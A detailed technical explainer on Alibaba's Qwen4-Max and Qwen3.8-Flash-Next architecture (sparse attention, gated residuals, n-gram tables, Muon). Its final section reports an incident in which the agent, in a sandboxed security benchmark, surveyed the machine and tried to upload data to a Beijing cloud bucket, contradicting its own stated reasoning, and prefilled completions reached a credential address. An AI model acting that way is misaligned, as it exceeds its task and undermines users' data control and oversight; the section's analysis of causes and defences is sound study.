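With GDN in three layers out of four, the remaining layers still do the full quadratic amount of work. QSA reduces it by searching the earlier text roughly and then reading only the best matches. In Flash-Next, as LMSYS explains, it works like this:

1. A small component called the indexer computes a short key of 128 numbers for each token. It averages these keys over every four consecutive tokens, so that each block of four has one key.
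2. The indexer computes four short queries for the current token and compares them with the key of every complete block.
3. The layer keeps the 512 blocks with the highest scores, which contain 2,048 tokens.
4. Ordinary attention runs on those tokens, plus up to three recent ones that don't yet fill a block. It never reads more than 2,051 positions.

Up to a constant, the score of block b for token i is

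Iᵢ,ᵦ = max(0, q₁·k̄ᵦ) + max(0, q₂·k̄ᵦ) + max(0, q₃·k̄ᵦ) + max(0, q₄·k̄ᵦ),

where q₁ to q₄ are the four short queries, k̄ᵦ is the block's averaged key, and the dot stands for multiplying two lists number by number and adding up the products. Negative results count as zero, so a bad match for one query can't cancel a good match for another.

The layer uses the averages only to find the blocks. In the last step it uses the original keys and values, so sharing a block with three other tokens doesn't blur a token's details. However, the averaging can hide an important token, so that the layer never selects its block.

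At a million tokens, the indexer scores 250,000 blocks and keeps 512, and the layer reads about 0.2 percent of the text. SemiAnalysis lists 24 query heads of 256 numbers each for these layers. Attention uses each of those numbers once for the key and once for the value, which makes 24 × 256 × 2 = 12,288 multiplications for every token it reads. The indexer needs only 4 × 128 = 512 per block. For the last token of a million-token text, one layer therefore needs:

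- with ordinary attention, 1,000,000 × 12,288 ≈ 12.3 billion multiplications;
- with QSA, 250,000 × 512 = 128 million for the indexer and 2,048 × 12,288 ≈ 25 million for attention.

The QSA total of 153 million is about 80 times smaller, and the search accounts for five-sixths of it.

DeepSeek Sparse Attention (DSA), the earlier method that QSA builds on, has the same imbalance, but more severely. Raschka, who writes guides to language model architecture, says the main difference is that DSA scores every token separately, while QSA scores blocks of four. This lets DSA pick out a single useful token without taking its three neighbours as QSA must, but scoring every token is slow. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ADIndex*, found that the DSA indexer could take up 54.2 percent of the chips' prefill time at 128,000 tokens. *Multi-layer Indexer* (2026) likewise reports that in long-context decoding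 the time goes to the selector rather than to the attention that follows it.

Blocks of four cut the indexer's work to about a quarter, but for a whole prompt of n tokens that work still grows quadratically, in proportion to n²/4 instead of n². SemiAnalysis's statement that the work of attention "stops growing with context length once the budget binds" is true only of the final reading step. According to *SPIN* (2026), DeepSeek-V4 also compresses the text fourfold before indexing it, and the indexer remains a major cause of delay between 512,000 and a million tokens.

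By the count above, the indexer needs as many multiplications as the attention step only when a text nears 200,000 tokens. LMSYS says the indexer begins to dominate a QSA layer's computation much earlier, at "a few thousand tokens". The indexer does go through more entries than the attention step once a text passes about 8,000 tokens, but its entries are much smaller.

Another way to save time is to search once and use the selection in several layers. In the Qwen team's tests on models with 35 billion parameters, sharing one selection between two attention layers took half the indexing time but fell short of full attention on RULER, while QSA matched full attention with a quarter of the indexing time. Sharing probably fell short because there are three GDN layers between one attention layer and the next, and different parts of the text matter by then. Sharing worked better when Flash-Next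 drafted several tokens ahead, since it can keep one selection for the whole draft. In tests with four drafting steps, the main model accepted an average of 4.07 tokens at a time, against 4.06 with full attention.

QSA saves almost no memory, because the layer has to keep every block in case it matters later. Flash-Next's settings imply about 25 gigabytes of keys and values at a million tokens, plus less than one gigabyte for the index. If all 48 layers used attention of the same shape, the total would be about 98 gigabytes, so the saving comes entirely from GDN. Much of the remaining cache may be unnecessary. Li and colleagues built a method that uses signals from the GDN layers to predict which keys and values will be needed to answer a later question. When they discarded nine-tenths of the cache, Flash-Next kept 98.8 percent of its accuracy on seven long-text comprehension tasks.

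### Training the indexer

An untrained indexer would select blocks at random, and a model relying on it would learn very little. Alibaba therefore trained Flash-Next with full attention first, then added QSA during continued pretraining on sequences of 256,000 tokens. The paper describes two stages.

In the dense distillation stage, the team trained only the indexer and left the rest of the model unchanged. The existing full attention served as a teacher. For each token, the team added up the attention of all the heads to see how much every earlier token received, and took the highest figure in each block of four as the block's target. Taking the maximum matters here. If one token receives 8 percent of the attention and its three neighbours receive none, the average is only 2 percent, and the block may not look worth selecting. Training then reduced the mismatch between the teacher's distribution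 over blocks and the indexer's, which the team measured with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

L = (1/N) Σᵢ D(âᵢ ‖ softmax(Iᵢ)).

Here âᵢ is the teacher's distribution for token i, softmax converts the indexer's scores Iᵢ into shares that add up to one, D is the divergence between the two, and N is the number of tokens. This stage took 1,000 steps and about 2 billion tokens.

A good indexer is not enough. Quality dropped clearly when the team switched straight to sparse attention after this stage, presumably because the other layers had always received information from the entire text.

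In the sparse training stage, attention read only the selected blocks, and the whole model trained together with the indexer for 8,000 steps, or about 200 billion tokens. The indexer continued to learn from the model's attention, but only within the blocks it had selected. By the end, the model's prediction error differed from that of a full-attention version by about 0.0001.

### What sparse attention costs in quality

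In the Qwen team's eight tests with short inputs, Flash-Next averaged 76.8 with QSA and 75.9 with full attention. QSA did worse only on MMMLU, by 0.7 points. Short inputs are not much of a challenge, however, because a prompt below 2,048 tokens fits within the budget, so QSA uses all the tokens that full attention would.

The long tests are more informative. RULER covers several tasks. In the version of MRCR that the team used, the model must find a specific item among eight similar ones scattered through a long conversation. The table shows the average RULER score over each range and the MRCR score at the upper end of each range.

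| Length in tokens | RULER, full attention | RULER, QSA | MRCR, full attention | MRCR, QSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 128,000 | 99.84 | 99.89 | 97.14 | 95.98 |
| 128,000–256,000 | 99.81 | 99.62 | 94.20 | 93.00 |
| 256,000–512,000 | 97.65 | 98.95 | 30.66 | 40.53 |
| 512,000–1 million | 90.08 | 93.00 | 20.71 | 26.44 |

QSA scores a little over one point lower than full attention on MRCR at 128,000 and 256,000 tokens. At longer lengths it scores higher, which is odd for a method that approximates full attention. This may be because full attention spreads small amounts of weight over hundreds of thousands of irrelevant tokens and QSA cuts them off, but the paper does not test this.

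The gains at the longest lengths also start from a very low score. Both versions lose more than half of their MRCR score between 256,000 and 512,000 tokens, once the text is longer than the sequences they trained on. Flash-Next has a standard window of 262,144 tokens, which users can extend to a million. At the extended length, it gets only about a quarter of a perfect score for finding the right item among eight, with or without QSA.

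The QSA scores also call for caution because they seem to come from the model before its training as an assistant, and the paper reports other shortcuts that looked harmless at that stage but did damage later. The final Flash-Next uses QSA and performs well in outside tests, so any such damage can't be severe. But nobody outside Alibaba can compare it with an otherwise identical finished model with full attention, because the company hasn't released one.

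### Why a faster kernel is not an equally faster model

At a million tokens, the Qwen team measured QSA as 7.6 times faster than full attention in prefill and 4.9 times faster in decoding. These are speedups for kernels, small programs that each perform one operation on a chip. The team timed only the attention operation, including the indexer.

The count of multiplications above suggested an 80-fold saving, most of which has already disappeared at this level. Chips multiply large, regular blocks of numbers very efficiently, but QSA also requires them to rank 250,000 scores and collect small pieces of data from all over memory. SemiAnalysis lists irregular memory access and index building among the factors that determine how much faster a sparse method runs in practice.

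A user notices less still, because attention is only part of the model. If attention takes a fraction f of the total time and becomes s times faster, the whole becomes

1 / (1 − f + f/s)

times faster. With f at one half and s at 7.6, the result is 1.8.

In published measurements of other parts of these systems, speeding up one component also produced a much smaller overall gain. For Qwen3.5, vLLM (2026) reported a GDN kernel that was up to 5.92 times faster but raised prefill throughput by only 13 percent. LMSYS made part of Flash-Next's Gated Residual, the widened connection between layers, 2.05 times faster and gained 7.6 percent in throughput. With DSA, Qi and colleagues made kernels up to 6.22 times faster at 256,000 tokens, but the overall speedup was 1.54 times at 128,000 tokens.

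How much QSA speeds up the whole model depends on the length of the text. At the end of a million-token prompt, ordinary attention in Flash-Next's 12 attention layers would need about 147 billion multiplications per token, compared with roughly 6 billion for everything else, so most of the kernel speedup should carry over to the whole model. At 32,000 tokens, ordinary attention would need fewer than 5 billion, and QSA's measured advantage begins only at 64,000 tokens. Someone who asks short questions will therefore gain almost nothing from QSA, while an agent that has worked for hours on a large codebase may gain a lot.

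Nvidia reports that Alibaba also tested a complete serving system. With contexts of a million tokens, 90 percent of which had already been processed and stored, Flash-Next handled prompts at 8.6 times the rate of Qwen3.7-Plus. This test is closer to what a customer would experience, but Qwen3.7-Plus uses almost three times as many parameters per token, so not all of the speedup is due to QSA.

### Tests by people outside Alibaba

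Because the model's weights are open, Li and colleagues could test it independently. They used SCBench, which asks several questions about the same long text, with texts of up to 262,000 tokens. On the seven comprehension tasks, the model scored 48.4 percent with its full cache, compared with 46.4 percent for Qwen3.8-27B, which uses ordinary attention in a quarter of its layers. The models differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of the attention method, but the result gives no sign that QSA hurts performance within the standard window.

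Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next vs. Claude Sonnet 5 (Adaptive Reasoning, High Effort)* also supports this. Flash-Next scored 80 percent on the firm's test of reasoning over long documents, and Claude Sonnet 5, an Anthropic model from June 2026, scored 77. On the overall index, Flash-Next scored 40 and Sonnet 5 scored 32. Flash-Next generated about 108,000 tokens per task, compared with 44,000 for Sonnet 5, and took more than three times as long, but it cost $0.37 per task compared with $1.79. A model that writes this much fills its context quickly, so it benefits more from attention that needs little compute.

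In *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*, Nguyen and Trinh (2026) tried to solve the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 offline, within twelve hours, on four modest chips with 24 gigabytes of memory each. To make room for longer caches, they deleted many of the 512 experts in each layer, which is possible with open weights but not through an API. With a tool for checking its own programs, the reduced model scored 56.67 on 120 hidden puzzles, compared with 44.03 for their best result with Qwen3.8-27B. The result shows that the model can remain useful without a large part of its weights, though it provides little evidence about million-token attention.

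### What carries over to Qwen4-Max

Alibaba has confirmed that Qwen4-Max uses the same two kinds of layer in the same proportion. *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델*, citing the launch post, reports that three GDN layers precede each QSA layer and that QSA again uses a light indexer to select small blocks. Qwen3.8-Max already had the three-to-one pattern, so the change in this part of the design is that QSA replaces ordinary attention.

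Alibaba has not disclosed the block size or token budget of Qwen4-Max. The 512 blocks, the limit of 2,051 positions and the speedups of 7.6 and 4.9 are all figures for Flash-Next. Qwen4-Max has almost twelve times as many active parameters and may well use different settings.

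## Wider layer connections, lookup tables and the scale-up to Qwen4-Max

Flash-Next also introduced wider connections between layers and a large lookup table for short phrases, and Qwen4-Max has both. Almost all the public evidence for them comes from the Qwen team's August paper. Its main tests of the new connections used models with 25 billion parameters, about a hundredth the size of Qwen4-Max.

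### The running sum between layers

Each layer of these models has two blocks, one for GDN or attention and one for the experts. A block doesn't replace the list of numbers that represents a token. It calculates a change and adds it to the list:

new x = x + F(x).

Engineers call this running sum the residual path. Every block takes its input from the sum, and after the last layer the model turns the sum into a prediction.

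During training, gradients, which indicate how to adjust each weight, travel back along the path from the last layer to the first, and the addition gives them a route around each block. The path also carries information forward whenever the model processes a token, both during and after training. The gates act on that information, and this in turn affects the gradients. Deutscher describes only the path's role in carrying gradients, presenting the residual as a shortcut for them and the new gates as a way to adjust their movement.

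The drawback of a single path is that later layers dilute what an early layer adds to the sum. In a 20-layer model, a block three-quarters of the way up receives the combined output of 30 earlier blocks. If all contributed equally, each would account for about 3 percent.

### How the Gated Residual reads and writes

The Gated Residual (GR) keeps four running sums, or branches, instead of one. According to *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture*, each block uses them as follows:

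1. It rescales each branch to a standard size. The rescaled branches are R̂₁ to R̂₄.
2. A small network takes in all four and computes a gate between 0 and 1 for every number in every branch.
3. The block multiplies each number by its gate and averages the branches, which gives its input, x = ¼(G₁⊙R̂₁ + G₂⊙R̂₂ + G₃⊙R̂₃ + G₄⊙R̂₄). The symbol ⊙ means multiplying two lists number by number.
4. The attention, GDN or expert calculation turns x into an output, y.
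5. The block adds y to every branch, but in different amounts: Rᵢ becomes Rᵢ + sᵢy, where each sᵢ is a single number between 0 and 2 that also depends on the current contents of the branches.

Each block controls reading much more finely than writing. SemiAnalysis lists a size of 320 for the small network's middle layer in Flash-Next, and the paper sets that size at one-eighth of the length of a token's list. Each list therefore has 2,560 numbers, and a block uses 10,240 gates to read but only four numbers to write. The team also tried finer control over writing and gained almost nothing. With these dimensions, the gating networks have about 630 million parameters in total, roughly a tenth of what Flash-Next uses for each token.

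The separate branches let a model preserve some information while it revises the rest. If the first layer writes strongly to one branch and later blocks barely change it, that branch still holds the first layer's output near the end. The Qwen team found this pattern when it compared a 20-layer GR model with an otherwise identical single-path model. The first GDN block supplied 2.0 percent of the input to the attention block in layer 15 of the single-path model, and 13.8 percent in the GR model. Each of the five GR models the team examined had exactly one long-distance branch. Connections through it typically skipped about 11 layers, compared with three or four for the other branches. The four branches start out interchangeable, so this difference develops during training.

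Most of the blocks that drew heavily on early outputs were attention blocks. That makes sense in a model where three out of four layers compress earlier text, but the comparison doesn't show that these connections caused the improvement in quality.

### What the wider path is worth

For its main ablation, the team trained four 25-billion-parameter models on 560 billion tokens each. The loss in the table is the average prediction error, so lower is better.

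| Connection between layers | Loss | Average of nine benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Single path | 1.617 | 50.91 |
| Four branches, same settings for every token | 1.596 | 52.49 |
| Four branches, settings computed for each token | 1.594 | 54.47 |
| Gated Residual | 1.590 | 54.66 |

The two middle rows are versions of an earlier design, manifold-constrained hyper-connections (mHC). Going from one path to four lowered the loss by 0.021 and raised the average score by 1.58 points. Computing the settings for each token raised the score by a further 1.98 points but lowered the loss by only another 0.002, so a team that looked only at loss might have dropped this more useful change.

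GR is barely ahead of the better mHC model, leading on just five of the nine benchmarks. The team calls the two comparable at this scale and chose GR mainly for its efficiency and stability. Unlike mHC, GR has no step that mixes the branches, so each block reads them from memory one fewer time.

Attention Residuals, a rival method the team tried, can reach a lower loss than GR. It keeps the outputs of all earlier blocks so that each new block can draw on them selectively. In a 28-layer model it matched GR's loss of 1.762, and with an added gate it reached 1.758. But a 28-layer model has 56 blocks, so the method has to keep up to 56 separate outputs available, compared with GR's four branches.

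Even four branches mean more data to move during use. The team halved this data by storing the branches at 8 bits per number instead of 16, with almost no loss of quality. It also tried restricting each block to the two branches with the highest gates. This seemed to do almost no harm during pretraining, but the model became clearly worse after its later training as an assistant, so the team abandoned the idea.

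### Looking up short phrases

Every language model begins by looking up a vector, a list of numbers, for each token. Flash-Next has about 248,000 tokens in its vocabulary and one vector for each. The vector for "Wales" is the same after "Princess of" as after "New South", so the model has to use its layers to distinguish the two meanings.

Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, reproduce an example of how many layers a model can take to recognise a familiar phrase. At the last word of "Diana, Princess of Wales", the model's internal state corresponds to a country in the United Kingdom after two layers, a royal title after four, and Diana herself only after six. Cheng and colleagues, most of whom work at DeepSeek, argue that a model shouldn't have to use several layers to reassemble a fixed phrase that it could look up.

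An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens, and an n-gram embedding gives short runs vectors of their own. A table of every possible pair would need 62 billion rows, and one of every possible triple 15 quadrillion. Flash-Next has 20 million entries for pairs and triples together, and finds them like this:

1. At each token, the software takes the pair and the triple of tokens that end there.
2. A hash function, a fixed piece of arithmetic, turns each of them into a row number.
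3. The server fetches the vectors in those rows from its ordinary memory.
4. In the model's second layer, a gate compares what it has fetched with the model's current representation of the token. The layer then adds the vector to the residual path, scaled up or down by the gate.

Many phrases have to share a row, because there are far more possible phrases than rows. Several hash functions with separate rows reduce the damage, since two phrases that collide under one function will rarely collide under all of them. The gate helps with the remaining errors. In Cheng and colleagues' version, which the Qwen team adopted, its value is

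α = σ(h·k / √d),

where h is the current representation, k is a key computed from the fetched vector (both rescaled), d is their length, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. A poor match gives a small α, and the layer adds little. This also helps when a phrase is ambiguous. The entry for "Princess of Wales" is always the same, while the text may concern Diana or Catherine.

The n-gram parameters are a table of vectors that the model learned in training, like its other weights. The table doesn't store user input or change as the model runs. Deutscher compares the parameters to a cache that saves the results of frequently repeated calculations, which describes part of their purpose but not how they work. The table is unrelated to the KV cache and to the cached input that Alibaba bills at a lower rate, both of which hold earlier results.

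The table can stay in ordinary memory because the row numbers depend only on the text. A server can work out which rows it needs as soon as it has the tokens, and fetch them while the first layer is still running. It can't do this with experts, because the router chooses them using numbers the model hasn't computed yet. Cheng and colleagues kept a table of 100 billion parameters outside the accelerator, the chip that runs the model, which slowed the model by less than 3 percent. *Pooling Engram Conditional Memory in Large Language Models using CXL* (2026) proposes putting such tables in a shared pool of memory.

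### Alibaba's table and DeepSeek's Engram

DeepSeek published its version, Engram, in January 2026, seven months before Flash-Next. According to *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델*, Qwen4-Max's table resembles Engram, but it is unclear whether the method is the same because Alibaba's launch post neither cites Engram nor gives formulas. There is no such doubt about Flash-Next, because the Qwen team's paper cites the Engram paper by Cheng and colleagues for the gate.

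DeepSeek put its Engram modules in layers 2 and 15 of a 30-layer model, whereas Alibaba found one layer sufficient. With the total table size held constant, the model averaged 47.94 on benchmarks with a table in layer 2 and 47.01 with the table split between layers 2 and 15. Without a table, it scored 45.44. Engram also merges variants of a token, such as "Apple" and "apple", which shrinks the effective vocabulary by 23 percent. The Qwen team tried this and saw no consistent gain.

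The two companies disagree more seriously about whether a table is a better use of parameters than experts. DeepSeek compared two models, each with 26.7 billion parameters (3.8 billion active) and trained on 262 billion tokens. One had 72 selectable experts per layer, while the other had 55 and used the freed parameters for a table. The model with the table scored higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge (60.4 against 57.4), and on BBH, a reasoning test (55.9 against 50.9). In smaller experiments, DeepSeek got the lowest loss by giving the table 20 to 25 percent of the parameters that are inactive for any one token.

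When Alibaba traded experts for table entries, it also found the lowest loss at 25 percent, but its average benchmark score was 58.2 with a table and 58.5 without one. Longer training may explain why the scores didn't improve. Alibaba trained on 300 tokens per active parameter and DeepSeek on about 70, so Alibaba's experts had more chance to learn common phrases without a table. Neither paper tests this explanation.

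Alibaba found the lookup table more useful when added to the experts than when it replaced some of them. The team kept the experts unchanged and trained models with tables from 20 to 200 times the size of the ordinary vocabulary.

| Table size, relative to vocabulary | Loss | Average of nine benchmarks | MATH | C-Eval (Chinese exams) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No table | 1.585 | 50.2 | 32.52 | 66.91 |
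| 20 times | 1.553 | 53.3 | 37.38 | 71.75 |
| 50 times | 1.541 | 53.6 | 37.32 | 72.12 |
| 100 times | 1.534 | 53.5 | 36.98 | 73.75 |
| 200 times | 1.526 | 53.3 | 35.34 | 74.94 |

The smallest table brought nearly all of the improvement in the average score. As the table grew, the loss kept falling but the average stayed flat, because better results in Chinese offset worse ones in mathematics. Loss counts every token equally, including the ends of names and stock phrases, where a larger table should help most, but predicting those tokens slightly better doesn't help with calculations. Flash-Next's table has 20 million entries, about 80 times its vocabulary, which is well into the range where the average stayed flat.

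### Muon and the stress test

In the same project, the Qwen team switched from the AdamW optimizer to Muon for most of the large matrices. An optimizer is the rule that converts gradients into changes to the weights. AdamW scales the change to each weight according to that weight's past gradients, while Muon treats a whole matrix of weights together. Muon averages recent gradients and then "orthogonalizes" the result, which makes the update roughly equal in strength in different directions, even if the raw update would have moved the matrix a hundred times as far in one direction as in another. The team kept AdamW for the routers, the ordinary embeddings and GR's gating networks, and used a version of Adam for the n-gram table.

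Changing the optimizer and the architecture together is risky in a long training run, where a sudden jump in the loss can waste days of work. Small models seldom have such jumps at normal settings, but they can if the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, is too high. The team therefore trained 25-billion-parameter models at two and four times the best learning rate, without lowering it over time as usual, and counted a spike whenever the loss rose more than 0.1 above its recent median.

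At twice the best learning rate, the Qwen3.5 design with AdamW had 4.3 spikes per 10,000 steps, while the two Muon models, with and without GR, each had 0.2. At four times the best rate, the AdamW model had 183. On 213 of 19,932 steps, its gradients also exceeded the clipping limit. Neither Muon model reached that limit, and the one with GR had no spikes.

Muon seems to account for most of this difference, since it helped so much even without GR. To test gating separately, the team returned to AdamW at three times the best learning rate and added a simpler gate of the kind used in GR. Spikes fell from 32.0 to 3.2 per 10,000 steps. The team's explanation is that a network needs to rescale its signals, and that without a gate it does so by letting a few internal values grow very large, which makes it fragile.

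Greater stability also allowed faster learning. In a test with a 156-billion-parameter model, the team used a learning rate 2.6 times that of the Qwen3.5 recipe and a batch (the amount of text per update) twice as large. After the same 419 billion tokens, the average benchmark score was 60.55, compared with 56.41 for the old settings. Flash-Next then trained without a spike.

### The design at full size

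Qwen4-Max combines all these parts in a much larger model. The four branches and the table in the second layer have the same basic design, but the proportions are different.

| | Flash-Next | Qwen3.8-Max | Qwen4-Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters without the n-gram table | 125 billion | 2.4 trillion | 2.4 trillion |
| Active per token | 6 billion | 95 billion | 71 billion |
| N-gram parameters | 51 billion | None | 328 billion |
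| N-gram share of the total | 29% | – | 12% |

Qwen4-Max has about 2.73 trillion parameters including its lookup table, which makes it about 14 percent larger than its predecessor. The 2.4 trillion total given by 凤凰网 covers only the "backbone", the part that does the computing. At two bytes per parameter, the table takes up 656 gigabytes. That would use a lot of accelerator memory, but it fits in the ordinary memory of a large server, where Alibaba may store it as it does for Flash-Next.

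The n-gram share of the parameters fell from about 29 percent (51 of 176 billion) to about 12 percent (328 of 2,728 billion), but Qwen4-Max may still have entries for more phrases. If it represents each token with 8,192 numbers, as Qwen3.8-Max does, 328 billion parameters make almost exactly 40 million entries, twice as many as in Flash-Next. The share would then have fallen because the backbone grew 19-fold while the number of entries only doubled. Alibaba has published neither the length of the vectors nor the number of entries, but the round number makes this inference plausible. A table of that size would be about 160 times the size of the vocabulary. In the small models, growing the table beyond 50 times the vocabulary lowered the loss without raising the average score, though a larger model may make better use of the extra entries.

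Alibaba reports that Qwen4-Max's pretraining finished without any loss spikes, which it credits mainly to the architecture and improved optimization. The published loss curve falls from about 1.8 to 1.04. If the loss is measured in nats, as is usual, the average probability (geometric mean) that the model gave the correct next token rose from about 17 percent to 35 percent over the curve. An untrained model's loss would be above 12, so the graph presumably leaves out the first steps.

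A smooth training run at this size is an engineering achievement, and it was expected from the stress tests. But Alibaba also reported smooth training in 2025 for Qwen3-Max, which had an older design and over a trillion parameters, so the absence of spikes doesn't by itself show that the new design was necessary.

### Bits per byte

Alibaba also compared Qwen4-Max with other models, using versions not yet trained as assistants. It measured bits per byte, which is a model's total prediction error on a text, in bits, divided by the text's size in bytes. An English letter usually takes up one byte, and a lower score is better. If a model gives the correct next token a probability p, the error for that token is −log₂ p bits, so a probability of one half gives an error of one bit and a probability of one quarter gives two.

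Dividing by bytes lets us compare models that split text differently. Suppose one model treats "Tuesday" as a single token and gives it a probability of 1/16, an error of four bits. Another splits it into "Tues" and "day", with probabilities of 1/8 and 1/2, for errors of three bits and one bit. The first model's error per token is twice as high, but both predicted the word equally well, with a total error of four bits over seven bytes, or about 0.57 bits per byte.

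On Alibaba's internal tests, Qwen4-Max's error was about 5 to 13 percent lower than Qwen3.8-Max's in knowledge, code, question answering, and science and mathematics. In knowledge, error fell 13.2 percent, from 0.560 to 0.486 bits per byte. Qwen4-Max also had the lowest error in all four areas when Alibaba compared it with GLM-5.3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3.1-Pro, according to *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델*.

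This is a large improvement for a model that uses fewer parameters per token, but it is less clear how much more capable the model is. Bits per byte is loss in another unit, and Alibaba's experiments showed that a bigger n-gram table can keep lowering loss without improving benchmark scores. Qwen4-Max has such a table, unlike Qwen3.8-Max, so part of the gap may come from better prediction of familiar phrases. The training data may also have changed, and Alibaba chose the test texts.

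### What Alibaba has not disclosed

Flash-Next came with a long technical paper and files that anyone could inspect. For Qwen4-Max, several basic facts are missing:

- The number of training tokens. The horizontal axis of the loss curve shows only the percentage of training completed. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter per token, so every trillion tokens would need about 4.3 × 10²³ operations. If Alibaba used 36 trillion tokens, as it did for Qwen3-Max, the total would be about 1.5 × 10²⁵, but nothing published supports that particular number.
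- The chips, the cost and the duration. Training on the new architecture was under way by 22 September, according to IT168's *阿里公布全模态模型新进展，Qwen4和下代视频模型均在训练中* (2026), but Alibaba hasn't given a starting date.
- The dimensions of the model, including the numbers of layers and experts and the length of each token's list. Qwen3.8-Max's model card gave enough of these to calculate where its parameters were.
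- Ablations at this scale. Alibaba hasn't shown a 2.4-trillion-parameter model without GR or without the n-gram table, and training one just for comparison would be extremely expensive. How much each part contributes to Qwen4-Max is therefore unknown, possibly even to Alibaba.

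## Cyber safety: the October file-upload report and the November data filtering

Sixteen days before Alibaba previewed Qwen4-Max, Cohere reported that Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, the open model that had introduced the Qwen4 design in August, had tried to send a file to a server in Beijing. Cohere is a Canadian competitor of Alibaba that sells AI models to businesses and governments. Its paper *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model* used the incident to challenge the common belief that data can't leave the building if the model runs on the customer's own servers.

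At the November launch, Alibaba announced that it had removed material on cyberattacks from Qwen4-Max's training data. The filtering is meant to make the model less useful to someone who asks for help with an attack. This is a different danger from the one Cohere had described, in which a model did something its user never asked for.

### One upload command

Cohere was testing Flash-Next on CTI-REALM, a Microsoft benchmark in which AI agents do the work of a security analyst. The agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with no internet access. Its task was to write a rule that detects when someone downloads and runs a malicious script.

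Constantin (2026) reports in *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing* that the model instead listed the files in a temporary folder, checked which file-transfer tools the machine had and read the machine's network settings. It then tried to upload a short test string to a storage bucket (a named container for files) on Alibaba Cloud in Beijing, but the sandbox blocked the request. Franzen (2026) points out in *Cohere's test caught an open source Qwen3.8 model trying to 'phone home'* that the upload contained none of the information the model had just gathered about the machine.

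Just before this, the model had written in its reasoning that it would use no tools. According to KIberblick's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next: Upload-Versuch nach Peking* (2026), which cites The Register, the reasoning also referred to an earlier conversation that never happened. This looks more like confusion about the task than a concealed plan, though it doesn't rule one out.

When Cohere ran the same prompt again, the model wrote a correct detection rule. According to Reuters' *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* (2026), Cohere put the frequency of the behaviour at fewer than one call in 100,000 and calculated that a service with 10 million agent actions a week could see as many as 100 such attempts. That estimate assumes that ordinary work triggers the behaviour as often as Cohere's tests did. Rates this low are hard to measure. If a tester sees one event in 100,000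 calls, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate runs from about one in 4 million to one in 18,000.

### Finishing a half-written command

To find out what had triggered the upload, Cohere used prefilling, in which a researcher writes the beginning of the model's output and lets the model finish it. Cohere wrote the start of a network command and sampled hundreds of completions.

In 23 to 36 percent of them, the model tried to contact an internal address where cloud servers get their temporary access keys. Cohere interpreted this as an attempt to grab credentials but acknowledged that the behavior does not prove intent. Legitimate cloud software routinely contacts the same address, so it must have appeared often in the ordinary code the model learned from.

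Cohere then added the option that saves a download to disk. The share of completions with a web address rose from 4 to 92 percent, and the share with a host on Cohere's watchlist, most often an Alibaba file proxy, rose from 0.5 to 23 percent. The first increase is unsurprising, because a command that saves a download needs an address, and it accounts for most of the second. If both pairs of figures cover all completions, watchlisted hosts went from about an eighth of the addresses (0.5 out of 4) to a quarter (23 out of 92), so their share of addresses doubled while their share of completions rose 46-fold.

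Prefilling also can't show how often the model does this unaided. That depends on two probabilities:

P(contacts such a host) = P(starts the command) × P(chooses such a host, once the command has started).

Cohere's experiment measured only the last of these. If the model started such a command once in a million calls and then chose a watchlisted host 23 percent of the time, a user would see the behaviour about once in 4.3 million calls. Critics made much the same objection, according to Bot Mutiny's *Cohere Says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Model Tried to Upload a File* (2026), a summary of TechCrunch's report. Cohere replied that the original upload attempt happened without prefilling.

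After developers asked for more evidence, Cohere published a trace of the incident and a script for repeating the prefilling test. KIberblick lists the limits of both. The trace ends before the result of the upload command. The script starts just before the web address and executes nothing. An Alibaba Cloud host was the most common among the 64 addresses it produced, but they also included placeholders and hosts at Amazon and Microsoft.

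### A habit from training or something planted

Most outside researchers thought the upload was a leftover from training. Сизов (2026) explains how this could happen in *ШІ модель Qwen від Alibaba намагалася надіслати файл до Пекіна з Канади*. Companies train agents in thousands of practice environments, where the model earns a reward for each task it completes and picks up habits. If Alibaba's environments regularly saved files to Alibaba's cloud, the model could have learned to do so by default. Cohere named this as one possibility, and its co-founder Ivan Zhang told TechCrunch that Cohere's own models had picked up strange habits in training simulators.

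Other critics thought the model was just doing its job. The task concerned a particular file-transfer tool, and an analyst writing a detection rule may well run a harmless version of the suspicious activity to see what appears in the logs. This explanation fits the facts less well, because the rule was supposed to catch a download followed by execution, as Franzen notes, and the model attempted an upload.

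The remaining possibility is that someone built the behaviour in. Cohere said it couldn't rule this out but offered no direct evidence. A test string would also be an odd thing to steal. Bot Mutiny reports that one initial sceptic who went through the published traces found strong evidence that Qwen can invent suspicious web addresses, but none that Alibaba had planted a backdoor.

The bucket may never have existed. When Franzen sent a request to the same address, Alibaba Cloud replied that there was no such bucket, though that doesn't show whether there had been one at the time of the test. The missing bucket makes it less likely that anyone was collecting data there, but some risk remains. On most cloud services anyone can register an unused bucket name, and the new owner might then receive whatever an agent sends there by mistake.

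Alibaba can search its training environments for the address, so its explanation would help. Alibaba had not answered VentureBeat or The Register by 27 October, according to KIberblick.

Cohere also published no results for other models under the same conditions. Without them, nobody can tell whether Qwen is unusual or whether a model trained on Amazon's infrastructure would also occasionally send files to Amazon. Cohere competes with Qwen and gains if governments become warier of Chinese models, which is a reason to want the comparison from someone else. Anyone with suitable hardware can run the comparison, because Flash-Next's weights are public.

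The incident qualifies the privacy argument for open weights. A hospital that runs a model on its own machines keeps its documents inside only if the model has no way to send them out. A chat model without tools can't upload anything, but an agent that can run commands on a networked machine can, and the reasoning it writes beforehand may not give a reliable warning. KIberblick recommends blocking all outgoing connections except those the task needs, and logging every tool call, including the blocked ones. These measures would work equally well whether the behaviour was planted or accidental.

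### What Alibaba changed in Qwen4-Max

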